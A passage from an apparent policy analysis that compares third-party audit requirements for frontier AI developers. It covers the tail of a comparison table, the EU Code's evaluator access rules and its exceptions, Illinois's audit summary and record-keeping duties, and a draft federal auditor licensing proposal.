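| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | Fee cannot depend on results, and no other financial interest | State register and conduct rules proposed in AB 1405 (2025 version) | "Independent", with no supervising agency named |
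| Use of findings | Developer explains their influence to the AI Office | Developer publishes a summary of the audit | Developer describes its own approach | Board committee oversees the reports |

The Code has the most detailed rules for testing models. Evaluators should get suitable access, computing power and time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. But a signatory can go without an outside evaluator if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The second exception could be important because evaluators are in short supply.

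Illinois requires a frontier AI developer to give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators could compare the report with what later happened.

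The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal bill (DLA Piper, 2026), would go further by having the government license and oversee auditors. Licensing could keep out unqualified auditors, and the threat of losing a licence would give the others a reason to be honest. But developers would still hire the auditors, so the regulator would have to check some of the audits itself to find lenient firms.
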